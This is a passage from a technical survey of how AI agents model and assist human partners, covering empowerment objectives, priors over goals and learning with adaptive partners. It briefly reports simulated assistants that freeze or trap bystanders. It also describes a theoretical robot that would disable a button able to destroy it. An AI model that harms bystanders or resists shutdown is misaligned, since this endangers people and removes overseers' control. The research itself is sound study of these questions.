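The theory leaves open whether ordinary training comes close to the best policy. The Overcooked experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this. Their recurrent network learned only from rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for intermediate steps, and nobody trained it to predict its partners.

Each partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and had a separate speed for each job, set by how many steps it had to wait between actions. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The test included partners faster and slower than any in training, although two of the waits had appeared in training. Unusually, the agent also had an extra action that set which job its partner was doing.

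In five small kitchens, this agent scored higher than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

The researchers used linear probes to find out what the network had stored in its memory. These simple classifiers predict a partner's speed from the numbers in that memory. The researchers recorded games with 46 partners, trained the probes on most of the games and tested them on the rest. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Later in the game, the probes were most accurate for the network that had trained with many partners and could direct those partners' work.

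The network that trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs held even less information about partner speed than the network trained with a single partner. Training with many partners was therefore not enough to make a network represent their speed. This fits the theory, since the best policy needs to tell partners apart only when they require different actions.

The single-partner network also shows why a successful probe is weak evidence on its own. The probes could recover some information about partners' speeds from that network, even though it had never needed to tell partners apart. A partner's behaviour can leave traces in a network's memory that the network never learned to use.

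A second experiment gives better evidence that the agent used what it remembered. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed during a game. In the test, the partner started out fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, then switched to the reverse halfway through. The agent mostly had the partner prepare ingredients before the switch and serve afterwards, and soup production recovered.

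In a third experiment, the agents could sense only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. They could not see their partners, so they could judge them only by the effects on their own work and reward. The partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random. The recurrent agent trained with a variety of partners cooperated much better with new partners than the other agents did. It delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

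The researchers chose conditions in which modelling a partner would help. A faster main agent learned to ignore differences between partners, and a slower one struggled to learn the task. In the first two experiments, they also trained each agent five times per kitchen and kept the highest-scoring run. The results show that training can produce a partner model, but not how reliably it does so.

These networks tracked how competent their partners were, but did not have to track their goals or beliefs. The main agent decided which job its partner was doing, so it never had to work out what the partner was trying to achieve. The partners were all programs with fixed policies, and none held mistaken beliefs or formed an opinion of the agent. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave to future work whether such simple networks can also learn to represent what a partner thinks of them.

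## The case for helping without inferring goals

An agent can also help a partner without working out what the partner wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. If the robot tries to infer where a person is going, it may open door B when the person wants door C. If it tries to widen the person's options instead, it opens both B and C. It has no reason to open door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

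An assistant of this kind can help with goals that its designer never thought of, because it doesn't rely on a list of possible goals. It also leaves the choice of goal to the person. Du and colleagues describe someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let them walk wherever they like.

### Measuring what a person can do

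Empowerment is a measure of how many different future states a person can bring about by acting. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its own surroundings. For a person in state s who is about to take T actions, it is

E(s) = maximum over p(a₁, …, a_T) of I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s)

Here S_T is the state after the last action, and p is a way of choosing the action sequence. I is mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the final state:

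I(A ; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the final state before the actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it describes what the person could do, regardless of what they are likely to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing an agent's controller and studying the body that is left.

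If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. Take a grid of five by five cells, where a person can step in four directions or stay put, and look two steps ahead:

| Person's situation | Cells they could be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre, no blocks | 13 | 3.70 bits |
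| In a corner, no blocks | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In the centre, with a block on each side | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same, after an assistant moves one block by one cell | 4 | 2 bits |

An assistant designed to raise the trapped person's empowerment will therefore move a block, but the formula doesn't account for which side the person wants to leave by. Empowerment also depends on how much control the person has over which cell they reach, as well as how many cells they can reach. If the floor were so slippery that every action sent the person to a random cell, their empowerment would be zero, because their choice of action would have no effect on where they ended up.

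### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues tested this idea in a similar grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal but cannot move the blocks in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and can slide a block into a neighbouring free cell. One version of the assistant maximises the person's empowerment, which it estimates by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and counting the distinct outcomes. The other version infers which of several candidate goals the person has, as in inverse planning.

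The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not arrive within 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
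| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

With a short and correct list, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and took about half as many steps from the centre. With a wrong list or a very long one, it failed about half the time from the centre. In the failures, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and slid a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant got no new evidence about the goal and left the block where it was.

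The long list contained the true goal, so a missing goal cannot explain those failures. The assistant acted before it knew enough, and its action prevented it from getting the evidence that would have corrected it. A better planner might have avoided this by considering that a block could cover the goal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this goal-inferring assistant than against goal inference in general. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since an assistant that switched to empowerment at that point would free the goal by moving the block.

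### A copilot for human players

Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A trained copilot could override the player's controls. It received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. Both versions of the copilot were rewarded in training for successful landings, and one also got a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable.

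True empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is playing, so the bonus used a rough substitute. From each state, the program simulated ten random trajectories and measured how much the final positions varied.

Each person played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which left the player more time to steer. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the craft, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

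When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the craft could not move anywhere else once it landed.

### Effective empowerment

Counting or sampling outcomes becomes impractical as the number of possible states grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach scale by changing both the quantity and the way of estimating it. Their effective empowerment is

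E = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ × I(person's action at t ; a later state | state at t)

The person's actions now come from their actual behaviour, so the measure covers the influence they exert rather than the most they could exert. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, and γ sets both how far ahead it tends to be and how much future influence counts.

The method estimates this with successor representations, lists of numbers that encode which states are likely to follow from the present one. A network learns them by matching each situation with a state that really followed it, picked out from a batch of states that followed other situations. It learns one version that includes the person's action and one that leaves it out. The difference between their scores estimates

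log [ P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state) ]

and the assistant receives this as its reward. If the person's action made the state that followed four times as likely, the assistant earns log 4. If the action made no difference, it earns log 1, which is zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to bring about situations in which the person's actions matter.

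In the block-moving grid, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With five to ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested assistants in Overcooked with a network that imitates human players:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
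|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without human participants, effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. But the methods it was compared with were weak: inferring the reward did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Its scores were also far below the cross-play scores that Gessler and colleagues reported for policies trained on the game's own reward, although the partners differ too much for a strict comparison.

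Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and what the person gains:

√E ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward

where β is how reliably the person picks better actions and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a noisily rational person, and a world in which every state stays reachable. It also assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, which is in effect a uniform prior over goals. The guarantee is an average over those goals, so it does not protect a person whose particular goal is one that empowerment works against.

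### Coding assistants that stop early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the routine parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

The assistant was trained on finished programs cut at random points. It learned to supply the text that came next, stopping before the probability that a language model assigned to the whole suggestion fell below a set minimum. If the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.25. With a minimum of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Predictable text carries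 little information about where the program is going, so a person who types it has little influence over the program's direction.

In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% preferred the trained one (p = 0.015). The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study does not show how much of the difference came from the stopping rule and how much from training in general. In tests with a simulated programmer, however, the assistant also beat versions trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

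This assistant relies on a prediction of what the programmer will type next, without inferring their purpose. It models its partner's behaviour and uses that model to find where the prediction becomes unreliable.

### Options nobody wants

People often achieve a goal by giving up options, and the hovering copilot is one case of this wider problem. Salge and colleagues warned in 2013 that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a desired state if that state offers few options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which limits where a family can travel on holiday, but people would not want an assistant to discourage it.

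An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can even choose a situation in which the person can achieve nothing they want, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and the assistant chooses between two control panels. The first has seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step, the person can flip one switch or wait, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore picks the useless switches. It makes the same choice if only final states are counted, as in the grid above, because the first panel then gives 6 bits and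 the second gives 2.3.

Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake. A person who only tries to reach the blocked goals never touches the switches, so their actual behaviour has no influence on the first panel. But any measure that ignores which outcome the person wanted has a second problem. Suppose a panel delivers whichever of two goals the person chooses 90% of the time. The choice and the outcome share 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each choice leads to the other goal, they still share 0.9 bits, although the person now never gets what they want.

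Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by counting goals instead of states. For each goal g that a person might have, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for delay. The person's power is

log₂ of Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals

where ζ is greater than 1, so that one certain option counts for more than two coin tosses. Useless switches add nothing to this sum, and swapped wires reduce every C(g) to zero.

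The measure also allows for human error. An assistant that maximises ordinary empowerment offers as many options as it can, but a long menu makes mistakes more likely. With ζ = 2 and a fairly error-prone person (β = 2), the best menu under Heitzig and Potham's formula has about six options. For the same reason, their robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys an order. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help. These results come from small mathematical examples, and nobody has yet tested such a robot with people.

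The robot never forms a belief about which goal a person has. Its designer still has to supply a set of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, which is much the same as what a robot that infers goals needs.

### More than one person

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grids with an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment ended up lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

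| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harm to the bystander was common with both objectives. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal themselves. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants, which did less harm when they used empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove a disturbance. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random when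 it estimated the user's future.

The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where maximising only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward, and there is no agreed way to weight one person's empowerment against the other's.

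Heitzig and Potham choose a rule that favours the person with less power. With two people who have I₁ and I₂ bits, one version of it is

total = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂))

Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.1, even though the plain sum is 4 in both cases. If both people start with 1 bit and one loses theirs, no gain for the other, however large, can make up for the loss.

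### Assistance and division of labour

The experiments that favour empowerment mostly involve a person who does the task and an assistant that removes obstacles. Teammates who share a task also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. If a soup needs an onion and a dish, and the person has set off for the onion, the agent should fetch the dish. But the original empowerment formula doesn't account for where the person is likely to go, so if both errands would leave the person with equally many options, the agent has no reason to prefer one.

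Effective empowerment takes actual behaviour into account, but it rewards the agent for making the person's actions matter rather than for finishing the work. In Coordination Ring, Myers and colleagues' agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. A good teammate might have finished the other soup instead.

An assistant that reasons about its partner's goal can do part of the work. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a building game in which only the simulated human partner knows the intended structure, so the assistant has to act while uncertain about it. This assistant placed around a quarter of the structure, and its partner needed many fewer actions than when building alone. An assistant comparable to code autocomplete placed about 2% and reduced its partner's actions from 245 to 240. The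 experiment did not include an empowerment agent for comparison.

### What the assistant still has to know

An assistant that maximises empowerment needs a model of what the person can do. Du and colleagues' assistant treated the person as able to step into any free neighbouring cell, and the robot with four doors had to account for one door being too small. If an assistant wrongly treats its user as able to climb stairs, it may clear the staircase and leave the lift blocked.

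Measuring empowerment also requires a time horizon. With a horizon of two steps, opening a door three steps away adds nothing to a person's empowerment. A longer horizon would include the door but require much more computation, because a person with five possible actions at each step has 25 sequences over two steps and nearly ten million over ten.

Finally, the designer has to decide which differences between states count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the assistant's description of the room includes every particle, it can raise its user's empowerment by giving them more ways to move dust around. A designer who leaves the particles out has already judged what people are likely to want.

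## What has to be specified before an agent can infer anything

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that someone has already specified. The designer of an agent with an explicit model of its partner must therefore decide much about who that partner might be before the agent sees it act. A policy learned in advance depends on similar decisions, though its designer may have made them without noticing.

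### What the designer decides

The agent in the two-station corridor could turn a single step into a probability of 88% because its designer had settled five things:

- which goals are possible (onions or dishes)
- how finely to divide them
- how probable each goal is before the partner moves
- how a goal produces actions (a planner, a cost of 1 per step, and β = 1)
- whether the goal can change (it cannot)

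A designer who works with types makes the same decisions, except that each type already contains its own rule for producing actions.

The effect of equal starting probabilities depends on how finely the designer divides the goals, so they are not neutral. If the designer splits the onion goal into "onions for soup" and "onions for salad", there are three equally likely goals, and the onion station has two thirds of the probability before anyone moves. One step left then raises it to 94% instead of 88%. The split is useful if the agent would fetch something different for a salad. But the partner's walk to the station gives no evidence about which of the two onion goals it has, so their relative probability stays as the designer set it.

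The prior also affects how the agent behaves. In their 78 two-player games, Albrecht and colleagues compared several ways of calculating a prior automatically. Giving more weight to types with which the agent could earn a lot consistently raised the agent's payoffs. Favoring types that would themselves earn a lot raised the partner's payoffs, the total, and the fairness of the split. The priors had these effects by changing the agent's opening moves, to which the partner then adapted.

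Whether a partner's goal can change matters once the partner finishes one errand and starts another. Suppose a partner walks three steps left to the onions, then turns and heads right for the dishes. An agent that assumes a fixed goal must see four steps right before it rates the dish station as more likely, because the first three only cancel the evidence from the steps left. An agent that allows a 10% chance of the goal switching before each new step needs only two. It is slightly less certain while the goal stays the same, giving the onion station 98.1% after the three steps left, compared with 99.8% for the fixed-goal agent.

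### A partner bound for somewhere else

Suppose the corridor continues past the onion station to a door at the far left that the designer did not think of. A partner who wants to leave starts in the middle and walks six steps left, three of them beyond the onions.

For the first three steps, the onion goal predicts a step left with probability 0.88. At the station itself, a partner who wanted onions would end up one step away whichever way it moved, so the goal predicts either direction with probability 0.5. Beyond the station, such a partner should turn back, and the probability of another step left drops to 0.12. A partner who wanted dishes would have stepped left with probability 0.12 every time. With unrounded figures, the likelihoods of the whole walk are:

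- onions: 0.88³ × 0.5 × 0.12² ≈ 0.00485
- dishes: 0.12⁶ ≈ 0.000003

The probability of the onion station is therefore 0.00485 / (0.00485 + 0.000003), or 99.94%, so the agent is almost certain that its partner wants the onion station, even though the partner has just walked past it.

The agent did have evidence against this. It gave each of the last two steps a 12% chance, or 1.4% for both together. But the steps were equally unlikely under both goals, so the ratio between the goals' probabilities did not change, and dividing by the sum cancelled out the low probability of the steps. The agent's confidence would stay at 99.94% however far the partner walked.

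A designer can add a hypothesis called "other", which predicts a step in either direction with probability 0.5. Its likelihood for the walk is 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.01563. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, "other" ends with

0.01563 / (0.01563 + 0.00485 + 0.000003) ≈ 76%

| Steps left | Onion station, closed list | Onion station, with "other" | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 59% | 33% |
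| 2 | 98% | 75% | 24% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 84% | 15% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 84% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 57% | 43% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 24% | 76% |

The extra "other" hypothesis makes the agent slower with ordinary partners. In the earlier example, the agent saves 1 point by committing early to the free station and loses 10 in a collision. With a closed list, it can commit after two steps. If it adds "other" and assumes that a partner with an unknown purpose gets in its way half the time, committing after two steps loses about 0.5 points on average, so it has to wait for a third step.

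A smaller prior reduces this drawback and delays the alarm only slightly. If "other" starts at 1%, it reaches only 6% after six steps to the left, but each further step left multiplies its odds relative to the onion goal by about 4, so it passes 50% on the eighth step.

The "other" hypothesis can show that the agent's list of goals is wrong, but not which goal is missing. After six steps in the same direction, it still gives even odds on the direction of the seventh. An agent with "leave by the door" on its list would have predicted much better. If the door is nine steps from the middle, that goal gives the walk a likelihood of 0.88⁶ ≈ 0.47 and would receive 96% of the probability, even with "other" included.

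### When a list is good enough to learn from

The convergence theorem for type-based agents required the partner's true type to be on the list. It extends a theorem from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) that requires only absolute continuity, which means that the agent's beliefs must give positive probability to any event that really has positive probability. An agent meets this condition if its beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, meaning some probability, however small, on the strategy its partner is actually using.

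Noisy rationality does not necessarily guarantee absolute continuity, even though it gives every possible walk down the corridor some probability. In a game of fixed length, absolute continuity requires little more than this. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that the condition is much stronger in an endless game, where it also covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time.

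Suppose a partner picks the left pot 70% of the time, at random, forever, and the agent considers only two types, one that picks it 50% of the time and one that picks it 90% of the time. Absolute continuity fails, even though both types could produce any finite record of choices, because the event "the left pot's share settles at 70%" has probability 1 in reality and 0 under either type. After 100 typical choices, the odds favour the 50% type by more than 1,000 to 1. The agent becomes certain of this better-fitting but wrong type, and keeps predicting a 50% chance of left however many more choices it sees.

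A prior spread smoothly over all shares from 0 to 100% solves this problem. The agent's estimate converges to 70% and its next-step predictions become accurate, even though a smooth prior gives any exact share, including 70%, a probability of zero. Absolute continuity is therefore enough for learning but not always necessary, since it can be enough for the list to come arbitrarily close to the truth.

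### Partners who are learning too

Partners who also learn are harder to list, because what they do depends on what they believe about the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek describe a circular problem in which an agent, Alice, needs a prior that allows for her partner Bob's true beliefs about her strategy, but her strategy depends on that prior.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many infinitely repeated games, if both players hold sufficiently varied beliefs and each chooses the best strategy given those beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result. Loosely, if each player can learn to predict any strategy it has anticipated, and the anticipated strategies are varied enough, then neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

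Suppose Alice lists every possible Bob who chooses his actions from the last round alone. Her best plan uses the whole history, because the history helps her work out which of these Bobs she has met. If Bob makes the same kind of list and plan, his behaviour also depends on the whole history, so the real Bob is not on her list and the real Alice is not on his. A longer list may not help, because the best reply to it may be more complex too. Two of Mu and colleagues' Follow-the-Leader agents failed when paired for a similar reason, since neither agent's list included a partner that was also estimating orders.

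This problem may be less severe for cooperation. According to Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible way of playing, and beliefs that allow this exist in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Norman thus answers Nachbar on whether such beliefs are possible, but two designers who have never spoken would still each have to choose suitable ones.

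An agent could hold incomplete beliefs about its partner instead of better ones. The essay *fixed points in mortal population games* raises this possibility through infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can model some aspects of its partner and assign no probabilities to others.

### No learner copes with every adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method, with or without a model of the partner, works with every partner who adapts. This limit applies even if the designer replaces a list with learning from results, for example by having the agent try each way of playing for a while and keep the one that scores highest.

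Some partners make this obvious because they never forgive. In one of their examples, Alice chooses left or right, and Bob can match her for 2 points or play safe for 1. One possible Bob plays left until Alice first plays right, then plays safe for ever. Another does the same with left and right swapped. Whichever side Alice plays first, one of these Bobs would play safe from then on. If she doesn't know which Bob she has, the best she can do is toss a coin and average 1.5 points a round, although she would have earned 2 by always choosing the side her Bob starts on.

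The main theorem excludes such grudges. It considers only partners with whom every fixed choice has the same long-run value whatever happened earlier, so that any mistake can be repaired. In the game used for the proof, Alice and Bob each pick one of N actions and earn 1 point if they match. For any method Alice uses, some forgiving Bob exists with whom her average falls short of her best fixed choice by at least (almost exactly)

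½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

This comes to about 0.06 points a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof builds two kinds of Bob. If Alice's method eventually settles on an action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he copies her only when she plays the action she was least likely to have chosen, so she probably never discovers that he would copy it. If her method never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action and plays at random for at least that long. He would match her after that if she stayed, but she nearly always switches first. A method that might either settle or keep exploring fails against one of these two Bobs.

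These Bobs know exactly how Alice learns and organise their behaviour around it, which a stranger in a kitchen would not do. If Alice's learning method may settle or explore for ever, Bob might need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable partner of this kind.

A milder form of the problem arises with ordinary learners. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play, which means he responds to whatever Alice has done most often so far. If she has played left for 100 rounds and then tries right for 50, he keeps playing left and she earns nothing from the trial. She would have to play right for more than 100 rounds before he switched. The longer they have played, the longer a fair test takes, so a learner that tests each option for a fixed time reaches the wrong conclusion.

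Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only for good reason. Bob might adopt a complicated strategy only if he expects it to beat every simpler one, or he might reason a limited number of steps about Alice. Either assumption rules out the pathological versions of Bob, but the designer still has to specify which partners are possible, now by their reasons instead of their behaviours.

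### When a wrong list does no harm

The corridor agent was wrong about its partner's goal, but the mistake may not matter. If the agent only needs to know whether the dish station will be free, it goes right and collects a dish, as it would have if it had known about the door. But if it is waiting at the onion station to hand something over, it may wait indefinitely.

Albrecht and colleagues separate these cases with an even simpler task, in which the agent has to pick the same action as its partner once. The partner alternates L, R, L, R. If the agent's list of types contains one that always plays R and another that repeats L, R, R, each is wrong about half the time. But both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent finishes by then whichever type it believes in. If the only type on the list plays R, L, R, L, the agent picks the opposite of its partner's action every time and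 never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical, meaning that the agent keeps taking actions it believes will complete the task, and those actions keep it in the same loop. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant, which left a block on the goal while the person stood waiting, was stuck in much the same way.

To say exactly when a wrong list is harmless, Albrecht and colleagues compare two versions of the interaction. In the ideal version, the agent always knows its partner's type. In the real one, it relies on its list and its beliefs. A probabilistic bisimulation between the two is a way of grouping situations so that:

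- both versions start in the same group
- finished situations are grouped only with finished ones
- from any two situations in the same group, the two versions move to each group with the same probabilities

If such a grouping exists, the agent is exactly as likely to finish within any given number of steps as it would be if it knew its partner's type. The listed types only have to lead the agent to actions with equivalent effects, and they don't have to resemble the real partner.

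Verification software can search for a bisimulation efficiently. The search requires the partner's true type, so a designer can use it in advance to check a list of candidate types against partners who seem likely to appear, but the agent cannot use it with a stranger. The search also covers only whether and when the agent completes its task, not the payoffs earned along the way.

### Testing a hypothesis while acting

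During the encounter, the agent needs a way to detect when none of its hypotheses fits its partner. Its posterior cannot show this because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of a single hypothesis, which may be one type or the agent's whole weighted mixture of types.

At each step, the agent records its partner's action and samples another from its hypothesis about the partner, given the same history. It then scores how well each series of actions fits the hypothesis. One such score divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the most likely action and averages the result over time. The agent repeats the sampling many times to learn how much scores vary by chance when the hypothesis is true. It rejects the hypothesis if chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one between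 the partner's score and the sampled score.

A cruder test of the same kind works in the corridor. If the partner wants onions, each step that could take it away from the onion station has a 12% chance of doing so. After the partner has taken six steps to the left, two of five such steps have gone away from the station, and the chance of at least two doing so is 11%. The corresponding chance falls to 2.6% after seven steps and 0.5% after eight. An agent that rejects a hypothesis when this chance is below 1% therefore drops the onion goal on the eighth step, even without a rival hypothesis.

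In simulations with partners who acted at random according to probabilities that changed over time, the full test was often close to 100% accurate, with up to 20 possible actions. But a score based only on how often each action occurred overall could almost never detect a wrong hypothesis, because all these partners used their actions about equally often in the long run.

The test did less well with partners who responded to the agent. It usually kept correct hypotheses but failed to reject many wrong ones. The agent sees only the reactions that its own behaviour provokes, so a hypothesis that predicts those correctly passes even if it is wrong about everything else. Accuracy improved when the agent acted at random, because this provoked more kinds of reaction, but acting at random is seldom a good way to work with a teammate.

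An agent that has rejected every type on its list needs a fallback. Albrecht and colleagues mention trying a new set of types or switching to a cautious default plan. In the robots' swerving game, the cautious plan would be to slow down.

### Telling goals apart from mistakes

Like the list, the rule that turns goals into actions can be wrong, and an agent cannot learn both the goal and the rule from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for the general case. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. For example, a trivial planner ignores the reward function and always produces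 the observed behaviour.

An agent using the noisy-rationality formula can infer the opposite of its partner's goal, because the formula depends on β × Q, which stays the same if both β and Q change sign. A partner who wants onions and usually takes the better step is therefore indistinguishable from one who hates onions and usually takes the worse step. Both models give every action the same probability in every layout, so observing the partner's actions never shifts their relative odds from the prior.

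Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and argue that this does not help identify what a person wants. Reversing the signs of both the person's reward and their way of pursuing it adds almost nothing to the program. It also takes little to describe a person who wants nothing and simply behaves as observed, or one who wants only to do whatever they do. They argue that a description people would accept is longer, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large those errors are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine, and an observer could not tell from the behaviour alone that this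 effect was a mistake.

The claim about length is the weakest step. A sensible description of a person may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behavior. The argument also seems to prove too much. An empty starting state and a law that lists every event in order could "explain" the physical world, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. But these objections don't address the reversed signs. The shortest program that predicts a person also might not separate wants from planning, in which case simplicity would produce good predictions but no goals.

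Good predictions are often enough for coordination. An agent that only has to stay out of its partner's way can use either version of the onion model, but an agent that has to help must know whether its partner wants the onions or wants to avoid them. Designers choose between the two versions by assuming that β is positive, which means that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because no observation could supply them. They still hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an agent infer the rest from data.

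A positive β still leaves more ordinary ambiguities. Suppose someone swapped the two stations while the partner was out of the room. The partner wants onions and takes three steps right, to where the onions used to be. An agent that assumes everyone knows the layout is then 99.8% sure that the partner wants dishes. Any agent that understands others by imagining itself in their place runs this risk, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* recommends that approach when there is no evidence about a partner yet.

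The designer can let each hypothesis combine a goal with a belief about the layout. The agent then considers both "my partner wants onions and thinks they are on the right" and "my partner wants dishes and knows where they are". These hypotheses predict the same steps until the partner arrives and either picks up a dish or turns round. A richer action model is more likely to include the true explanation, but also more likely to include several that fit equally well, so the agent may need to wait longer or find other evidence.

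### Goals built from parts

A designer can also specify goals by supplying their parts and rules for combining them. If a goal is one, two or three different kitchen jobs in order, defining six jobs gives the agent 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 possible goals. The designer can base the prior on the same rules, for example by making a goal less probable with each extra job.

Such a language leaves fewer gaps than a hand-written list but is still closed, since it can't express the goal of a partner who wants to leave the kitchen. It also makes inference harder to compute, because an agent that simulates a plan for every goal does work in proportion to the number of goals, which can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

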